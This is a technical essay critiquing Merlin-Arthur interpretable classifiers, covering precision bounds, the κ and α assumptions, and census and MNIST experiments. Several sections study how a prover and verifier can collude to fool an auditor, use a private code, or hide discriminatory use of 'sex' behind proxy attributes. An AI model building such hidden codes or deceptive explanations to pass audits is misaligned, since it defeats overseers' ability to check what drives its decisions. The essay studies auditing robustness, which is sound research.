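The fish are spread out in class 1, where no two share an image, and packed together in class −1. *Asymmetric feature correlation*, written κ, measures how far a dataset permits this. Take a set of features F, and let F* be all the inputs that contain at least one of them. For a class l and a feature z in F, define

κ_l(z, F) = P_{−l}[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] / P_l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*],

where P_l is the probability among inputs of class l and P_{−l} the probability among inputs of the other class. The numerator is high if the features in F tend to occur together in the other class. The denominator is low if they are scattered over class l. Then

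κ = max_l max_F E_y[ max_{z ∈ F, z ⊆ y} κ_l(z, F) ],

where y is a random input of class l that belongs to F*. In words, each such input gets the highest ratio among its features from F, and κ is the largest average of these ratios that any class and any set of features can produce.

For the six fish and class 1, the numerator is 1 because the only image in class −1 that contains a fish contains all six. The denominator is 1/6 because six images in class 1 contain a fish and each fish appears in one of them. The ratio is 6 for every fish, so the average is also 6. The fruits also give 6 and no other set gives more, so κ = 6.

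Rearranging the ratio shows why it matters:

κ_l(z, F) = (P_{−l}[z ⊆ x] / P_l[z ⊆ x]) ÷ (P_{−l}[x ∈ F*] / P_l[x ∈ F*]).

The quotient before the division sign is the frequency of the feature z in the wrong class divided by its frequency in the right one, which determines the precision of z. The quotient after the sign is the same ratio for the whole set. This ratio is 1 for a single fish and (1/7)/(6/7) = 1/6 for the set of all fish.

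Completeness and soundness give information only about the set of features as a whole. At least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in class l contain a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur. If Morgana is perfect, at most ε_s of the inputs in the other class contain such a feature. The quotient for the set is therefore at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c), and the average quotient for individual features is at most κ times this. Wäldchen and colleagues use this to derive a bound on precision over the whole dataset, which they extend to imperfect players.

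Correlation between features is harmless when it is the same in both classes. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so every ratio is 1, however strong the correlation. Chang and colleagues assumed independence, which excludes all these harmless cases.

However, independence doesn't guarantee a small κ. Suppose ten features occur independently, each in 1% of the inputs of one class and 99% of the inputs of the other. About 9.6% of the inputs in the first class contain at least one of the features, and each feature occurs in roughly a tenth of those. In the second class, nearly every input contains each feature. The ratio between these frequencies is about 9.5, and κ is at least as large. Merlin could never use these features to signal the first class, because most inputs in that class contain none of them and Morgana could show them on almost every input in the second. But κ is a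 maximum over all sets of features, including those that are useless to Merlin. The proof of the precision bound only requires the ratio for features that he uses to convince Arthur, so κ may be much larger than necessary.

### Counting features

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most K, the largest number of features that any input contains. For each input y of class l in F*, let f(y) be its feature from F with the highest ratio, and let q(z) be the probability that f(y) = z. Every input for which f picks z must contain z, so P_l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] ≥ q(z). The average ratio is therefore

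Σ_z q(z) · P_{−l}[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] / P_l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] ≤ Σ_z P_{−l}[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*].

The sum on the right is the average number of features from F in those inputs of the other class that contain at least one of them. This average can't exceed K. In the fish example, the crowded image contains six features, so the bound is exact.

The bound's usefulness depends on what counts as a feature. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 484 square patches of 7 by 7 pixels. A review of 100 words has 96 phrases of five consecutive words, but more than 75 million ways to choose any five words. Even if κ were only 484, the bound would guarantee an average precision of only about 0.67 at a soundness error of 0.1%, assuming balanced classes, perfect completeness and a perfect Morgana.

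If a feature can be any set of pixels, an image with d pixels has up to 2^d features, and κ can be exponentially large. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example, one class consists of a single, entirely red image, and the other consists of every image with exactly m red pixels. The features are all possible sets of m red pixels. Each occurs in only one of the images with m red pixels, but the entirely red image contains them all. So κ equals the number of these features, which is the number of ways to choose m pixels from d. With 20 pixels and m = 10, this is 184,756.

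Using concepts instead of pixels does not by itself solve the problem. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) describes a system that converts an image into a list of concepts, such as the shapes and colours of objects, from which Merlin and Morgana each select up to m to show Arthur. The paper states that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an image. This would follow from the bound above if a feature were a single concept. But the paper treats Merlin's whole selection as the feature, and counts another image as containing it only if the image agrees on every selected concept. The bound therefore depends on the number of possible selections, which can be much larger than the number of active concepts.

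A small example contradicts their claim. Suppose Merlin shows two of four concepts. One class has six images, each with a different pair of active concepts, and the other has one image with all four active. Each pair occurs in one image of each class, so κ is at least 6, although no image has more than four active concepts. If Merlin shows five of ten concepts, the same construction gives a lower bound of 252. The claim is correct only if Merlin shows a single concept. This mistake doesn't affect the paper's experiments, because Turan and colleagues use the theory only as motivation and acknowledge that κ can't in general be estimated from data. But it removes their main reason for expecting κ to be small.

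### Why κ is hard to estimate

Wäldchen and colleagues consider it impossible to bound κ for most real datasets. The number of possible sets F grows exponentially with the number of features, and evaluating even one set requires knowing how often its features occur in each class. These frequencies are rarely known for complex data, and anyone who knew them could calculate the precision directly, without κ.

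Finding a set with a high ratio when searching a sample would be evidence that κ is large, but failing to find one proves little. A feature that occurs in just one image of the sample looks perfectly precise, even if half of all the images that contain it belong to the other class.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore assume that κ is small, and give two reasons why a large κ might do no harm in practice. First, Merlin and Arthur have to apply a strategy learned from training data to test data, so an intricate set of pixel patterns that only works on the training images would fail. This seems a good argument against memorised codes, but it is weaker against a set that follows a learnable rule, as the fish do. Second, Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that if κ is computationally hard to estimate, it should also be hard for Merlin and Arthur to exploit.

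### The difficulty of deceiving an auditor

Wäldchen (2023) proves a version of this conjecture in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*. The proof represents a dataset as a graph with three groups of vertices: inputs in a class, inputs outside it, and features. An edge connects each feature to every input that contains it. Merlin chooses a feature for each input in the class, and Arthur accepts or rejects each feature as evidence for the class. Completeness and soundness are defined as usual, but only for this class and against a perfect Morgana.

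Merlin and Arthur now collude to make Merlin's average precision as low as possible while keeping their completeness and soundness errors within the limits ε_c and ε_s. An auditor who measured only these errors would then approve a system whose explanations are worthless.

Wäldchen shows that this task is at least as hard as *densest-k-subgraph*, a well-known problem about ordinary graphs: given a graph with n vertices, find the k vertices with the most edges between them. The proof converts any such graph into a dataset:

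- Each vertex v becomes an input y_v outside the class.
- Each edge between vertices u and v becomes two inputs in the class and two features. Both inputs contain both features. No other input contains the honest feature, so its precision is 1. The inputs y_u and y_v also contain the deceptive feature, so its precision is 0.5.

Let E be the number of edges, so that the class has 2E inputs. Wäldchen sets the limit ε_c = 1/(2E + 1). Rejecting Merlin's choice for even one input would exceed this limit, so Arthur must accept every feature Merlin uses. The other limit is ε_s = k/n, so Morgana can fool Arthur on at most k inputs.

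If Merlin always used the honest features, completeness and soundness would be perfect. But whenever he uses the deceptive feature for an edge between u and v, Morgana can use it to fool Arthur on y_u and y_v. He can therefore deceive only on edges within some group of k vertices. If he does so on t edges, his average precision is 1 − t/(2E). To minimize this, he must find the k vertices with the most edges between them.

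For example, let k = 3 and take a graph with four edges, made of a triangle and a fourth vertex attached to one corner. If Merlin chooses the triangle, he can deceive on three edges, which lowers his precision to 0.625. If he chooses the extra vertex, the corner it is attached to and one other corner, he can deceive on only two, and his precision is 0.75. Finding the best group is easy here but becomes very hard in large graphs.

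Since densest-k-subgraph is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the most deceptive strategy unless P = NP. An approximate solution might be good enough for the colluders, so Wäldchen also limits how well they can approximate that strategy. If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate densest-k-subgraph within a factor of n^(1/4−ε), for any ε > 0. The dataset has m = 2E features, which is less than n². A polynomial-time algorithm that came within a factor of m^(1/8−ε) of the greatest possible deception would therefore approximate densest-k-subgraph within a factor of n^(1/4−2ε), which contradicts the conjecture.

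Wäldchen also considers colluders who fix how uninformative their features must be and try to keep the soundness error low to avoid an auditor's notice. The factor for this version is m^(1/4−ε), but the proof relies on a stronger conjecture about hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices.

These results are too weak to make the measured errors a reliable guide to precision. Completeness and soundness determine the precision of all the accepted features taken together, as with the set of all fish. Merlin's average precision should lie between this value and the lowest that perfect colluders could achieve. Wäldchen notes that the imprecision, 1 minus the precision, can differ between these two extremes by a factor of order m. The hardness result only concerns a factor of about m^(1/8). With a hundred million features, that is a factor of 10, whereas the gap can be of the order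 of a hundred million.

Wäldchen replies that in practice Merlin's precision only has to be well above 0.5, and concludes that his features will be "far from uninformative". This seems too strong, because the hardness is worst-case. Worst-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets, which may look nothing like real ones. In the fish example, κ can be arbitrarily large, yet the deceptive strategy is obvious. Wäldchen acknowledges the general problem, noting that training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case but machine learning often succeeds at it. A more convincing result would show that deception is hard on average, which would require knowing what graphs real datasets produce.

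### The state of the Dense-vs-Random conjecture

The conjecture at least concerns random graphs, so it is a promising basis for such an average-case result. Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev (2016) state it formally in *Minimizing the Union*. Consider a random graph with n vertices and an average of about n^α edges per vertex. Someone may have hidden a group of k ≤ √n vertices in it, each with about k^β edges to others in the group. The conjecture is that if β is below α by a fixed margin, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether the group is there.

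With a million vertices and α = 0.5, each vertex has about 1,000 edges. In an average group of 1,000 vertices, each vertex has about one edge to the rest of the group. In a hidden group of the same size with β = 0.4, each would have about 16. The conjecture is about the limit of large graphs, but it implies that even a density difference this large can be infeasible to detect.

The conjecture has not been refuted. *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (Chlamtáč, October 2026) uses it as evidence that a network design problem has no better algorithm of a certain kind. The best support comes from *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (Jones, Potechin and colleagues, 2023), which proves that sum-of-squares, a powerful family of algorithms that use convex optimisation, fails in the range where the conjecture predicts hardness, for k up to √n. Even versions that take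 much longer than polynomial time fail. The proof doesn't rule out algorithms outside the family.

Nobody has proved from P ≠ NP alone that densest-k-subgraph is hard to approximate. According to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi, 2026), approximating it is not known to be NP-hard even within a factor of 1.001. The known hardness results need stronger assumptions, and the paper lists three that rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor: that a large, fully connected group hidden in a random graph is hard to detect, that unsatisfiable random instances of the logic problem 3-SAT are hard to recognise, and that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time.

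OpenAI's AI refuted the last of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", October 2026). Wäldchen's theorem is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP and the Dense-vs-Random conjecture. Both concern polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial. But the refutation is a reason to be less confident in unproved hardness assumptions generally, including the Dense-vs-Random conjecture.

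## Comparing the provers' strength instead of assuming optimal play

The min-max theorem assumes that Morgana never overlooks a feature that would fool Arthur, but no feasible search can guarantee this for images. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that allows all three players to play badly and relies instead on a comparison of how often the two provers succeed.

Fix a class l. Let F_l be the set of features that Merlin selects from inputs of class l and that Arthur accepts as evidence for l. Let F_l* be all the inputs, from either class, that contain at least one of these features. The *relative success rate* of Morgana is

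α = min_l P_{−l}[A(M̂(x)) = l | x ∈ F_l*] / P_l[A(M(x)) = l | x ∈ F_l*].

α is the smaller of two ratios, one for each class l. The numerator is how often Morgana convinces Arthur of l on inputs of the other class that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. The denominator is how often Merlin convinces Arthur of l on inputs of class l that contain such a feature. For example, if Morgana succeeds on 60% of the relevant island images and Merlin on 80% of the relevant boat images, the ratio for boats is 0.75.

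This requires less of Morgana than optimal play in two ways. First, she only has to find features that Merlin also uses. She can miss an odd pattern of pixels that would fool Arthur without lowering α if Merlin never shows it, because the theorem is about the quality of Merlin's features. Second, she only has to succeed about as often as Merlin does, so a hard search lowers α only if it is harder for her than for him.

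The allowance for Merlin's failures is small, though, because he convinces Arthur on at least a fraction 1 − ε_c of each class, and the denominator is therefore at least 1 − ε_c. With a completeness error of 5%, a Morgana who succeeds half of the time has an α between 0.5 and 0.53. When completeness is high, α is almost the same as Morgana's success rate. More importantly, the new guarantee weakens gradually as α falls, whereas the min-max theorem doesn't apply at all to an imperfect Morgana.

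### The bound on precision

Suppose the completeness and soundness errors are at most ε_c and ε_s in each class. Theorem 2.11 of Wäldchen and colleagues is

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − κα⁻¹ε_s / (1 − ε_c + κα⁻¹B⁻¹ε_s).

Here κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, and B is the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one, so B = 1 for balanced classes.

Anyone with labelled test data can measure ε_c, ε_s and B, but has to assume κ and α to use the theorem. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that α cannot in general be estimated from data either, because the numerator concerns wrong-class inputs that contain one of Merlin's features, and a weak Morgana overlooks exactly these inputs. One could search the other class for every feature Merlin used on the test set, but in complex data a feature rarely occurs twice.

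Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are both O(1), which roughly means that they stay within constant limits. This assumption supports a claim about what happens as the errors approach zero, but it gives no numerical guarantee for a single dataset, because the constants could be as different as 100 and 0.01.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the players are trained. This matters because finding small features with high precision is NP-hard for neural networks with two or more layers, even approximately, so nobody can expect an efficient method to always succeed. Wäldchen and colleagues propose training with whatever heuristic works and then checking the result on test data, as people already check the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

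### Deriving the bound

This example illustrates the proof with 1,000 inputs from class l and 1,000 from the other class, where ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01, κ = 10 and α = 0.5.

1. *Merlin's accepted features cover most of class l.* He convinces Arthur on at least 950 of the 1,000 inputs, and each of these contains a feature from F_l.
2. *They cover little of the other class.* Morgana fools Arthur on at most 10 inputs there. If Merlin always succeeds where one of his features is present, she succeeds on at least half of the wrong-class inputs that contain one, so there are at most 20 of them.
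3. *κ passes from the whole set to single features.* As a set, Merlin's features are at most 20/950 ≈ 0.021 times as frequent in the wrong class as in the right one. By the definition of κ, the average ratio for single features is at most 10 times this, or 0.21.
4. *The ratio limits the precision.* With balanced classes, a feature whose ratio is t belongs to the wrong class with probability t/(1 + t). This function is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average ratio, 0.21/1.21 ≈ 0.17.
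5. *Merlin's failures count in full.* On up to 5% of the inputs, Merlin's feature doesn't convince Arthur, and the proof allows for the possibility that these features have precision 0.

The average precision is therefore at least 1 − 0.17 − 0.05 ≈ 0.78.

Step 2 also works if Merlin sometimes fails. Let q be his success rate on the inputs of class l that contain one of his convincing features. Morgana's success rate on the corresponding inputs of the other class is at least αq, so

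P_{−l}[x ∈ F_l*] · αq ≤ ε_s and P_l[x ∈ F_l*] · q ≥ 1 − ε_c.

Dividing one inequality by the other removes the unknown q:

P_{−l}[x ∈ F_l*] / P_l[x ∈ F_l*] ≤ ε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)).

The bound thus depends on ε_s and α only through the ratio ε_s/α. Suppose a perfect Morgana would fool Arthur on 2% of inputs, always with one of Merlin's features. If we replace her with one who finds these features half as often, the measured ε_s falls to 1%, but α falls to 0.5, so the guarantee stays the same. The theorem therefore corrects for a weak Morgana if we know how weak she is. If we just assume that α is 1, a weaker Morgana lowers the measured ε_s and makes the guarantee look better.

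### How fast the guarantee weakens

The next table keeps ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01 and balanced classes. The last column gives the bound on mutual information that follows from its inequality with precision. The maximum possible is 1 bit.

| κ | α | Guaranteed average precision | Guaranteed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
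| 100 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 |

In the last row, Merlin's features could have a precision of 0.5 and carry no information, even though Arthur is right on 95% of Merlin's features and is fooled by only 1% of Morgana's. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 with these values of κ and α would require a soundness error of at most one in 4,000.

Class imbalance hardly changes the precision in the first row, but it greatly reduces the guaranteed information. If one class makes up 90% of the inputs, the guaranteed precision is still 0.94, but the class entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the guaranteed information falls from 0.67 bits to 0.14. This is a serious problem when there are many classes, because Turan and colleagues apply the theorem by comparing each class with all the others combined. With 1,000 equally common classes, the entropy of each comparison is about 0.011 bits, so the inequality guarantees some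 information only if the average precision exceeds 99.9%. They cite imbalance as one reason for not calculating numerical bounds.

The dataset of fish and fruits shows that κ can't have a much smaller effect in general. With n fish and n fruits, ε_c = ε_s = 1/(n + 1), κ = n and B = 1. Merlin and Morgana both find a convincing feature whenever the image contains one, so α = 1. The bound becomes

Pr(M) ≥ n/(n + 1) − [n/(n + 1)] / [2n/(n + 1)] = 1/2 − 1/(n + 1).

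The true precision is 1/2. The bound is 0.36 for n = 6 and 0.49 for n = 99, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows, so it is asymptotically tight in this example. A bound with √κ in place of κ would be false, since it would be about 0.90 for n = 99. The example doesn't imply that the bound is close to the true precision for other datasets, where Merlin may not exploit the worst set of features.

### When the same algorithm is weaker for Morgana

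Giving both provers the same algorithm does not guarantee that α is close to 1, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset as a counterexample. They still expect α to be large on realistic data if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

In class −1, every image has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each of these images has a partner in class 1 with the same k pixels and many other non-zero pixels. Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels of an image from class −1, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels of an image from class 1. Arthur answers −1 if he sees k pixels with the sum s, answers 1 if he sees k + 1 non-zero pixels, and otherwise answers "don't know". He always classifies the image correctly when Merlin chooses the features.

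For example, let k = 3 and s = 100. An image from class −1 has the values 17, 32 and 51, which Merlin can read off. Its partner has the values 9, 17, 26, 32, 38, 51 and 70, and Morgana must find the three that add up to 100. With seven numbers there are only 35 combinations. With 100 non-zero pixels and k = 50 there are about 10²⁹, and finding one that adds up to s is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-hard.

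If each image contains only its partner's feature, every feature Merlin uses for class −1 occurs once in each class and so has precision 0.5. His features for class 1 have precision 1, because no image in class −1 has k + 1 non-zero pixels. With balanced classes, the average precision is 0.75. If Morgana solves 1% of her puzzles, then ε_c = 0 and ε_s = α = 0.01. Someone who set κ and α to 1 would wrongly conclude that the average precision is at least 0.99. With the correct α, the lower bound is at most 0.5, which is true but useless.

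The cause here is the pixels surrounding Merlin's features for class −1. Merlin looks for these features in class −1 images, where the surrounding pixels are all zero and the features stand out, while Morgana looks for the same features in class 1 images, where the surrounding pixels hide them. Asymmetric feature correlation isn't the cause, because the features are equally spread out in both classes.

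The example is artificial and needs very precise pixel values. If pixels can take only 256 values, as in ordinary images, dynamic programming solves these puzzles quickly. But Morgana would have to be designed around the fact that Arthur adds up pixels, and a general-purpose optimiser isn't. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the context to make only a limited difference to the search for most real data. This is plausible when nobody has designed the features to be hard to find, but they don't prove it.

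### A Morgana who searches at random

For one simple algorithm, α has a lower limit that we can calculate. Morgana draws a random feature of the input, tries it on Arthur, and repeats this up to n times or until she fools him. If the input contains K features and only one of them would fool him, each draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/K. Merlin's success rate can't exceed 1, so

α ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

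When n is much smaller than K, this is approximately n/K. Wäldchen and colleagues' paper gives the limit as K/n, which must be upside down, because K/n would fall as Morgana searched longer.

A person in the census data has 3,432 seven-attribute features. A thousand random draws give an α of at least 0.25, and reaching 0.95 takes about 10,300. Trying the features in order would need only 3,432 attempts to cover them all. But even an α of 0.25 guarantees a precision of 0.91 when ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01, κ = 1 and the classes are balanced.

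For images, the limit is too weak to be useful. With 10⁷⁹ possible features, a billion draws only ensure that α is at least 10⁻⁷⁰. Morgana may do far better if many features would fool Arthur. If one in a thousand would, 3,000 draws will find one 95% of the time. But relying on this requires knowing how common such features are on the inputs in question, which is as hard to establish as α itself.

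### Setting κ and α to 1

The assumptions can easily disappear from the formula in applications. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, apply the theorem to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model. Merlin hides parts of the document while trying to keep the evidence for the right answer, and Morgana hides parts to make Arthur answer wrongly. Their main formula is

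Pr(M) ≳ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s),

which is Theorem 2.11 with κ, α and B all equal to 1. In an appendix, they assume that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin, and argue that a large κ would arise only in malformed data that one could filter out beforehand.

The paper illustrates the formula with errors of 10% each, which give a precision of 0.8 and 0.28 bits of information. If κ/α were 2 instead of 1, the guarantee would fall to 0.14 bits, and if it were 5, to less than 0.01. The guarantee is therefore sensitive to fairly modest departures from the assumption.

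Both provers in this system rank the parts of the document by hiding one sentence or word at a time and seeing how Arthur's probabilities change. But Merlin's task can be easier than Morgana's. If two sentences each state the answer, hiding either one alone changes little, so the ranking can't distinguish them from filler. Merlin only has to keep one of the two, while Morgana has to hide both. If each prover hides 60% of the sentences and the ranking is no better than chance for these two, Merlin keeps at least one with probability about 0.64, and Morgana hides both with probability about 0.36.

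Morgana's mistakes lower the measured soundness error and so raise the reported bound. *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's blog post about the same work, argues that imperfect provers only make the bound more conservative, but this is true only of Merlin, whose mistakes raise the measured completeness error. The post's better argument is that the researchers compared the provers' choices with an exhaustive search over all possible selections and found close agreement, which is direct evidence about Morgana's strength. This check is feasible only for short documents or large units of text, because a document of forty sentences already allows more than a trillion selections.

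### Finite samples and biased data

So far ε_c and ε_s have been the true error rates. In practice we estimate them from a finite test set, which may also differ from the data that the classifier will meet in use. Wäldchen and colleagues' Lemma B.6 adds two corrections to each measured error. With probability at least 1 − η,

ε_c ≤ ε_c^test + ε_dist + ε_sample and ε_s ≤ ε_s^test + ε_dist + ε_sample,

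where ε_sample = √(ln(4/η)/(2N)). Here N has to be the number of test inputs in each class. The printed lemma divides each class's errors by the size of the whole sample, which would halve the measured error rates if the classes are balanced.

With 5,000 inputs per class and η = 0.05, ε_sample is about 0.021. Even this small error can weaken the guarantee considerably, because κ/α multiplies the soundness error. For measured completeness and soundness errors of 0.05 and 0.01, κ = 10 and α = 0.5, the guaranteed precision falls from 0.78 to 0.53. Much of the loss comes from the lemma's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the lower variance of rare-event counts. Exact binomial limits would give a guarantee of about 0.72 for the same data.

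ε_dist is the *total variation distance* between the test data and the real data within a class, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two distributions. A larger test set doesn't reduce it, and it can't be measured from the test data alone. If it were 0.05, the guarantee in this example would fall to 0.33 even with unlimited test inputs.

Lemma B.5 treats biased data differently, by looking at one feature at a time. For a feature z, let d_z be the difference between the probability that an input containing z belongs to a given class in the test data and the same probability in the real world. Write p for the precision that Theorem 2.11 guarantees. Then for any δ, with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)/δ, the feature that Merlin selects from a random test input has a real-world precision of at least

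1 − δ − d_z.

The lemma is printed with α in place of α⁻¹, which would make the guarantee improve as Morgana gets weaker. With p = 0.94 and δ = 0.2, at least 70% of test inputs yield a feature whose real-world precision is at least 0.8 − d_z.

This means that most of Merlin's features are either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the test data. Wäldchen and colleagues mention a well-known image collection in which water is a strong sign of a boat. If Merlin shows water for boats and the errors are small, then water indicates boats in that collection. A person who knows that plenty of water has no boats on it can conclude that the collection is biased. The lemma is useful here because it identifies a particular feature to check. But somebody has to recognise the feature as suspicious, which is easier with water than with fifty scattered pixels.

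### An auditor's Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the theorem to examine commercial classifiers. Suppose the law required a company that screens job applicants to use a Merlin-Arthur classifier with high completeness and soundness. Wäldchen proposes taking the classifier's own past decisions as the true classes. Completeness is then perfect by definition, because the auditor is asking what the company based its decisions on, not whether it chose good applicants. The auditor brings a separate Morgana and measures how often she can make Arthur reverse a decision. If she rarely succeeds, the auditor can inspect Merlin's features for race, sex or attributes that strongly correlate with them.

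With ε_c = 0 and balanced classes, the bound simplifies to

Pr(M) ≥ 1 / (1 + κε_s/α).

Suppose the auditor measures a soundness error of 1% and knows that κ is 10. If the auditor's Morgana is as successful as the company's Merlin, the features have an average precision of at least 0.91. If she is only a tenth as successful, the guaranteed precision is only 0.5, so the features may be worthless. The auditor can't tell which case applies from these measurements, because they are the same in both.

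The argument therefore depends, as Wäldchen and colleagues note, on whether the auditor's Morgana is computationally as powerful as the company's Merlin. The company has the advantage because it designs both Merlin and Arthur, may have far more computing power, and has a motive to choose features that outsiders will struggle to find. An auditor could demand access to Merlin and have him argue for the wrong class. Both provers would then use the same algorithm, but this would fail completely on the subset-sum dataset, because Merlin's method of showing every non-zero pixel only works in the class where nothing else is visible. The auditor would do better to try several kinds of search, with more computing time than Merlin uses, and see whether the soundness error keeps rising. If it does, the earlier measurements were too low. If it stops rising, that is some evidence for a high α, though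 the searches may all share the same weakness.

Turan and colleagues give their provers matching architectures and call this heuristic evidence that α is close to 1. They also say that their soundness figures measure robustness only to the adversary they trained. This evidence may be enough for a company checking its own product in good faith, but it is much weaker when the company has something to hide.

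Even a successful audit shows only correlation. A feature can have high precision because it influences the decision or because both depend on something else. In the census data, a person's relationship status strongly indicates their sex. If Merlin shows relationship status, the auditor learns that it is informative about the decisions, but not whether the company cares about relationships or is using them as a proxy for sex. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether relying on such a feature is discrimination.

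## What experiments with Merlin-Arthur classifiers measured

Theorem 2.11 holds regardless of how the three players learn, so only experiments can show whether training makes their errors low enough for the bound to be useful. Wäldchen and colleagues ran two main tests. On handwritten digits, they compared the bound with the measured precision of Merlin's features. On census data, they tried to train a Merlin that would hide discrimination.

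### Training the three players

Arthur is a neural network that gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". Each prover picks at most k pixels of an image, and Arthur sees only these, with fixed or random values in place of the rest. Let A_c be the probability that Arthur gives to the right class and A_0 the probability he gives to "don't know". There are two losses:

- Merlin's loss is −log A_c, calculated on the pixels Merlin picks.
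- Morgana's loss is −log(A_0 + A_c), calculated on the pixels Morgana picks.

Merlin picks pixels to make the first loss small, and Morgana picks pixels to make the second large. Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) · (Merlin's loss) + γ · (Morgana's loss),

where γ sets the weight on soundness. Suppose Arthur gives 0.7 to "don't know", 0.1 to the right class and 0.2 to the wrong one. With natural logarithms, this answer costs him 2.3 on Merlin's pixels but only 0.22 on Morgana's, where abstaining is acceptable. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to favour soundness, which also made training more stable. They alternate between training Arthur on masked images and on complete ones.

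The experiments used two kinds of prover. An *optimiser* searches each image afresh, using up to 200 steps of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for constrained optimisation. A *network* learns from the training images and then picks the pixels of a new image in one pass. While Arthur can't be fooled, a Morgana network has nothing to learn from and its training diverges, so if Arthur later becomes vulnerable, it reacts slowly, whereas an optimiser finds the weakness at once.

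A Merlin implemented as an optimiser needs the true class of an image to calculate its loss, even at test time. Completeness with this Merlin therefore measures how well it can support a class it was given, which is different from an ordinary classifier's accuracy on new images.

### Handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues trained one set of classifiers to tell 2 from 4 and another to tell 6 from 9, using digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. To estimate the precision of a feature, they searched for all the images that contained it and counted how many belonged to each class. One feature that Merlin picked from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s.

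For a single feature, these counts are too small to be conclusive. If the precision were only 0.8, all 13 images would still belong to the right class about 5% of the time. Averaging over many features removes most of this noise, but the estimates may also be biased. If the count includes the image that the feature came from, a feature that occurs nowhere else has a measured precision of 1, and larger features are more likely to be unique in this way.

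The bound stayed below the measured average precision in every setting. It was close for large masks (large k) but fell sharply for small ones, where the results also varied most across ten training runs. One reason is that Arthur tended to stop recognising one of the two classes when he saw few pixels, and the theorem applies the worse class's completeness error to both. If Arthur recognises every 2 but only half of the 4s, with a soundness error of 1% and κ = α = 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.48, even when all of Merlin's features are perfect. Using each class's own completeness error in the proof would give 0.74. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training Arthur to be equally complete on both classes.

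The experiments used three pairings of provers: two optimisers, two networks, and a hybrid with a network as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana. The bound was closest to the measured precision when both provers used the same method. In the hybrid, Merlin has to apply what he learned from the training images to new ones, while Morgana searches each test image directly. His failures raise the completeness error and her successes raise the soundness error, so the bound falls even if his features are as good as before. The theorem's α is probably above 1 in the hybrid, so assuming α = 1 makes the bound too pessimistic.

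Wäldchen and colleagues take the result as evidence for their assumption that κ and α are O(1), but note that the assumption needs testing on more datasets. I think the evidence is weak. The test could have refuted the assumption, but a dataset with a large κ can also pass it, because Merlin may well never exploit that κ. Suppose both errors are 2% and the measured precision is 0.98. The bound is 0.96 if κ/α is 1 and 0.31 if κ/α is 100, and the measured precision is above both.

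One could estimate α on MNIST, because Merlin's features occur in several images. This would involve collecting the images of the wrong class that contain a feature Merlin used and counting how often Morgana fools Arthur on them. Wäldchen and colleagues do not report this count.

An experiment without Morgana used the digits 1 to 5 to measure how much information Merlin conveys by his choice of feature, beyond what the feature itself reveals. *Fano's inequality* limits how uncertain Arthur can be about the class if he is rarely wrong. With five classes and an error rate P_e, the remaining uncertainty is at most H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂ 4, where H_b is the binary entropy. If Arthur is wrong 5% of the time, this is about 0.39 bits. If the features themselves leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty, at least 1.1 bits must have come from a private code between Merlin and Arthur.

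Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even for small masks, although the features carried little information about the class. When Morgana was included and the soundness error was below 5%, this measure of cheating fell to zero, and Arthur made more mistakes when the masks were small. This is good evidence that the adversary prevents codes in practice, and this evidence doesn't depend on κ or α.

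### Hiding "sex" in census data

In the census test, the classifier had to accept men and reject women, as a discriminatory employer might. Merlin could show Arthur only one attribute of each person. Wäldchen and colleagues added a penalty β to Merlin's loss for showing "sex". At first, they also removed "relationship" and "marital status", which are strongly correlated with sex. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women.

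| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty (β) | What Merlin shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | successful discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | successful discrimination, but Morgana can exploit the code |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | successful discrimination, openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | other attributes | accuracy of 0.45 |
| 0.67 | 10, with "relationship" and "marital status" restored | mostly relationship | accuracy of 0.71 |

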